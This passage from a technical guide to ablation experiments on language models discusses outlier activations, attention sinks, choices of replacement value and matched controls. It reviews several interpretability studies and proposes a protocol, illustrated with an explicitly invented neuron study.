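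The faulty version is especially risky in a model with outlier coordinates. Each group of 64 outputs corresponds to 64 fixed coordinates of the residual stream. If one of them is an outlier, the same-numbered "head" could appear important across layers. Huang did not test for this, but it would be easy to compare the harmful groups with a list of the model's outlier coordinates.

With the corrected code, Huang selected the five most important heads on half of the 200 examples and measured their effect on the other half, so that chance patterns in the selection data wouldn't inflate the result. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers.

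Huang drew each type of control 1,000 times. If $k$ of $B$ control draws have an effect at least as large as the target's, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

None of the 1,000 draws matched the selected heads, so $p \approx 0.001$, the lowest value possible with that many draws. Many ablation studies use a single random control, which can't give such a probability.

These heads clearly matter for copying, but the evidence that they are specific to copying was much weaker. Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying and compared the result with the same difference for random heads. This gave $p = 0.078$, and a larger run with 500 examples gave $p = 0.274$, so the heads may matter for much else too.

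Measuring only accuracy would have missed some of the effects of removing heads. GPT-2 small solved none of the arithmetic problems, so its accuracy on them could not fall. It solved 99.5% of the copying problems, but removing a head can lower the model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. Log-probability shows a change in both cases.

Huang's audit used only zero ablation and did not match the control heads by output size or attention to the first token. Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the whole network. The control for a group of five heads averages the effects of removing each head separately, so it can't show whether heads compensate for one another.

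### Repeating an experiment with other replacement values

A result that holds for several replacement values is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that serve language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, ablated them and measured accuracy on every other task. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they ablated the neurons in three ways. Each cell below gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains.

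| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods show the same pattern, but the size of the effect differs. Within a domain, counterfactual ablation lowers accuracy two to eight times as much as the other two, because it inserts values that belong to a different answer and so pushes the model towards that wrong answer. The modules seem real, but counterfactual ablation overstates how much the model loses when it merely lacks these neurons.

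Massive activations are also unlikely to explain these results. If the selected neurons included ones that the whole model depends on, zeroing them should have harmed every domain, but the drop outside the target domain was below one point. The selection method also tends to exclude such neurons, because it scores each neuron by the difference in its activation between two versions of a problem, multiplied by the gradient. A neuron that writes the same constant in both versions scores zero, however large the constant is. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may also tolerate this kind of ablation well, since Qin and colleagues had to zero 45 neurons to cripple it.

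Han and colleagues also varied the number of ablated neurons. Ablating the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so testing only the larger set would have made the effect look far less selective.

Li and Subramani repeated their circuit study using position-specific means instead of zeros as replacement values, and reached the same conclusions. For circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Position-specific means preserve the first token's constants and remove only text-specific information, but they do about as much harm as zeros. Losing the constants therefore can't be the main reason that ablating these circuits lowers accuracy.

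Although the two selection methods agreed, the circuits were not specific to their tasks. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. For circuits made of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, including a head that gave 7.9 times as much attention to the BOS token as to the rest of the prompt. A circuit can therefore pass the test with a matched control and still consist largely of parts that every task needs, including an attention sink.

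In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for neurons behind helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models, which score answers by how well people would like them. They chose zero ablation over mean ablation because mean ablation gave results that varied more from model to model. Low variance is weak evidence that a method measures the right thing, since zeroing an important constant would also reliably damage a model.

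Tanwar and Atanasova ranked neurons by average activation and ablated the top 10%, so a neuron that always writes a large constant would rank near the top. They did not match their random control by magnitude. Mean ablation would have preserved such constants, which could be one reason the two methods behaved differently.

Ablating the helpfulness neurons lowered scores on many helpfulness tests and raised them on others. Twelve of these tests offer two answers, so guessing would score 50%. After the ablation, all 12 scores were closer to 50% than before. Very high scores fell (from 95.6% to 74.0% on one test), and very low ones rose (from 22.8% to 34.7% on another). When the researchers ablated the harmlessness neurons in the model trained for harmlessness, 11 of the same 12 scores moved closer to 50%. General damage would also move scores toward 50%, so the increases don't rule it out.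 Ablating magnitude-matched neurons would show whether the selected ones do anything more specific.

### A protocol

The following steps combine these checks. They add little work once the code for the main ablation exists.

1. **Locate the outliers** with the same model, BOS setting and type of text as in the ablation. Record their coordinates, tokens and usual values, and the blocks that write them.
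2. **Choose the replacement value** to fit the question. Position-specific means are a good default for testing whether a component carries information. Report zero ablation as well, and state what the means average over.
3. **Spare or restore the outliers** in a second run. Sparing means leaving the weights or neurons that write them out of the ablation. Restoring means ablating everything as planned but resetting the outlier activations to their usual values after each block, from the step-up block until just before the step-down blocks.
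4. **Report the sink rate and the size of the hidden vectors** before and after each edit. Give the root-mean-square size separately for the sink token and for ordinary tokens, since an average over a long text would hide a change at one token.
5. **Draw many matched controls**, with the same number, type and layers of components and a similar output size. Select the target on one set of examples and evaluate it on another.
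6. **Vary the dose** by ablating fewer components and by scaling them down instead of removing them completely.
7. **Test unrelated tasks** and the loss on ordinary text. Use log-probabilities where accuracy is close to its floor or ceiling.

Restoring a massive activation is usually better than sparing the neuron that writes it. The same neuron can write useful information to other coordinates, and sparing it leaves that information in place, whereas restoring resets only the outlier. The restored values should be fixed averages, because values copied from an intact run on the same text could bring back information the ablation was meant to remove.

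### An invented neuron study

In this hypothetical study, whose numbers are all invented, a team claims to have found 200 "legal reasoning" neurons in a Llama-style model. The team ranked all neurons by average activation on legal texts and zeroed the top 200. Accuracy on four-option legal questions fell from 72% to 26%, while zeroing 200 random neurons lowered it by one point. The table shows what the protocol might add.

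| Condition (invented data) | Legal questions | Chemistry questions | Loss per token | Sink rate | Size of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 72% | 70% | 2.0 | 94% | 48 |
| 200 random neurons zeroed | 71% | 70% | 2.0 | 94% | 48 |
| 200 selected neurons zeroed | 26% | 25% | 9.3 | 3% | 0.6 |
| Same, massive activations restored | 61% | 68% | 2.1 | 93% | 48 |
| Selected neurons set to position-specific means | 62% | 68% | 2.1 | 94% | 48 |
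| 200 matched neurons set to position-specific means | 69% | 69% | 2.0 | 94% | 48 |

The third row undermines the claim. The model fails chemistry questions as well as legal ones, the attention sinks are gone, and the first token's vector has shrunk by a factor of 80. Restoring the massive activations recovers 35 of the 46 points lost on legal questions, so most of the original effect depended on the outliers.

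Replacing the selected neurons' activations with position-specific means still lowers the score by 10 points on legal questions and only 2 on chemistry, compared with 3 and 1 for the matched neurons. Suppose that 14 of 1,000 matched draws lowered the legal score at least as much as the selected neurons did. Then $p = 15/1{,}001 \approx 0.015$. The team could reasonably claim that the selected neurons carry information that helps with legal questions, contributing about 7 points more than similar neurons, but not that they contain the model's ability to reason about law.

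Varying the number of neurons zeroed would support the same interpretation. Zeroing only the top five might lower the legal score to 27%, and zeroing the other 195 might barely lower it further. With the massive activations restored, the score might instead fall gradually, to 72%, 68% and 61% after zeroing 5, 50 and 200 neurons. A sharp drop from zeroing a few neurons suggests that the ablation removed a constant the model depends on, although a small group of neurons with an essential function could also cause one.

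If the sink rate had returned to 93% in the restored run while the legal score stayed at 28%, massive activations would not explain the damage, and the team would have a much stronger case.

### What sparing the outliers can hide

Restoring outliers removes a confound only if they are not part of the function under study. In the hybrid models that Su and colleagues tested, removing the spikes at the first token harmed retrieval far more than it harmed physical reasoning. A researcher who restored the spikes in every run would find little damage to retrieval and could miss that retrieval depends on the spikes.

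Using fixed averages also removes any information carried by variation in the outliers' values, which is a greater risk with BERT's outlier dimensions than with LLaMA2's massive activations. But it preserves an outlier's location, so if the outlier marks the first full stop, a component that helps the model find sentence boundaries could appear unimportant.

The same problem arises with attention heads that use the sink to regulate their output. If a head attends to a name when it contributes to the output and to the sink when it doesn't, its use of the sink is part of how it processes names. Leaving the sink intact is still the right choice for testing whether some other component stores the name, but in a study of what determines when the head is active, it would leave the mechanism under study out of the ablation.
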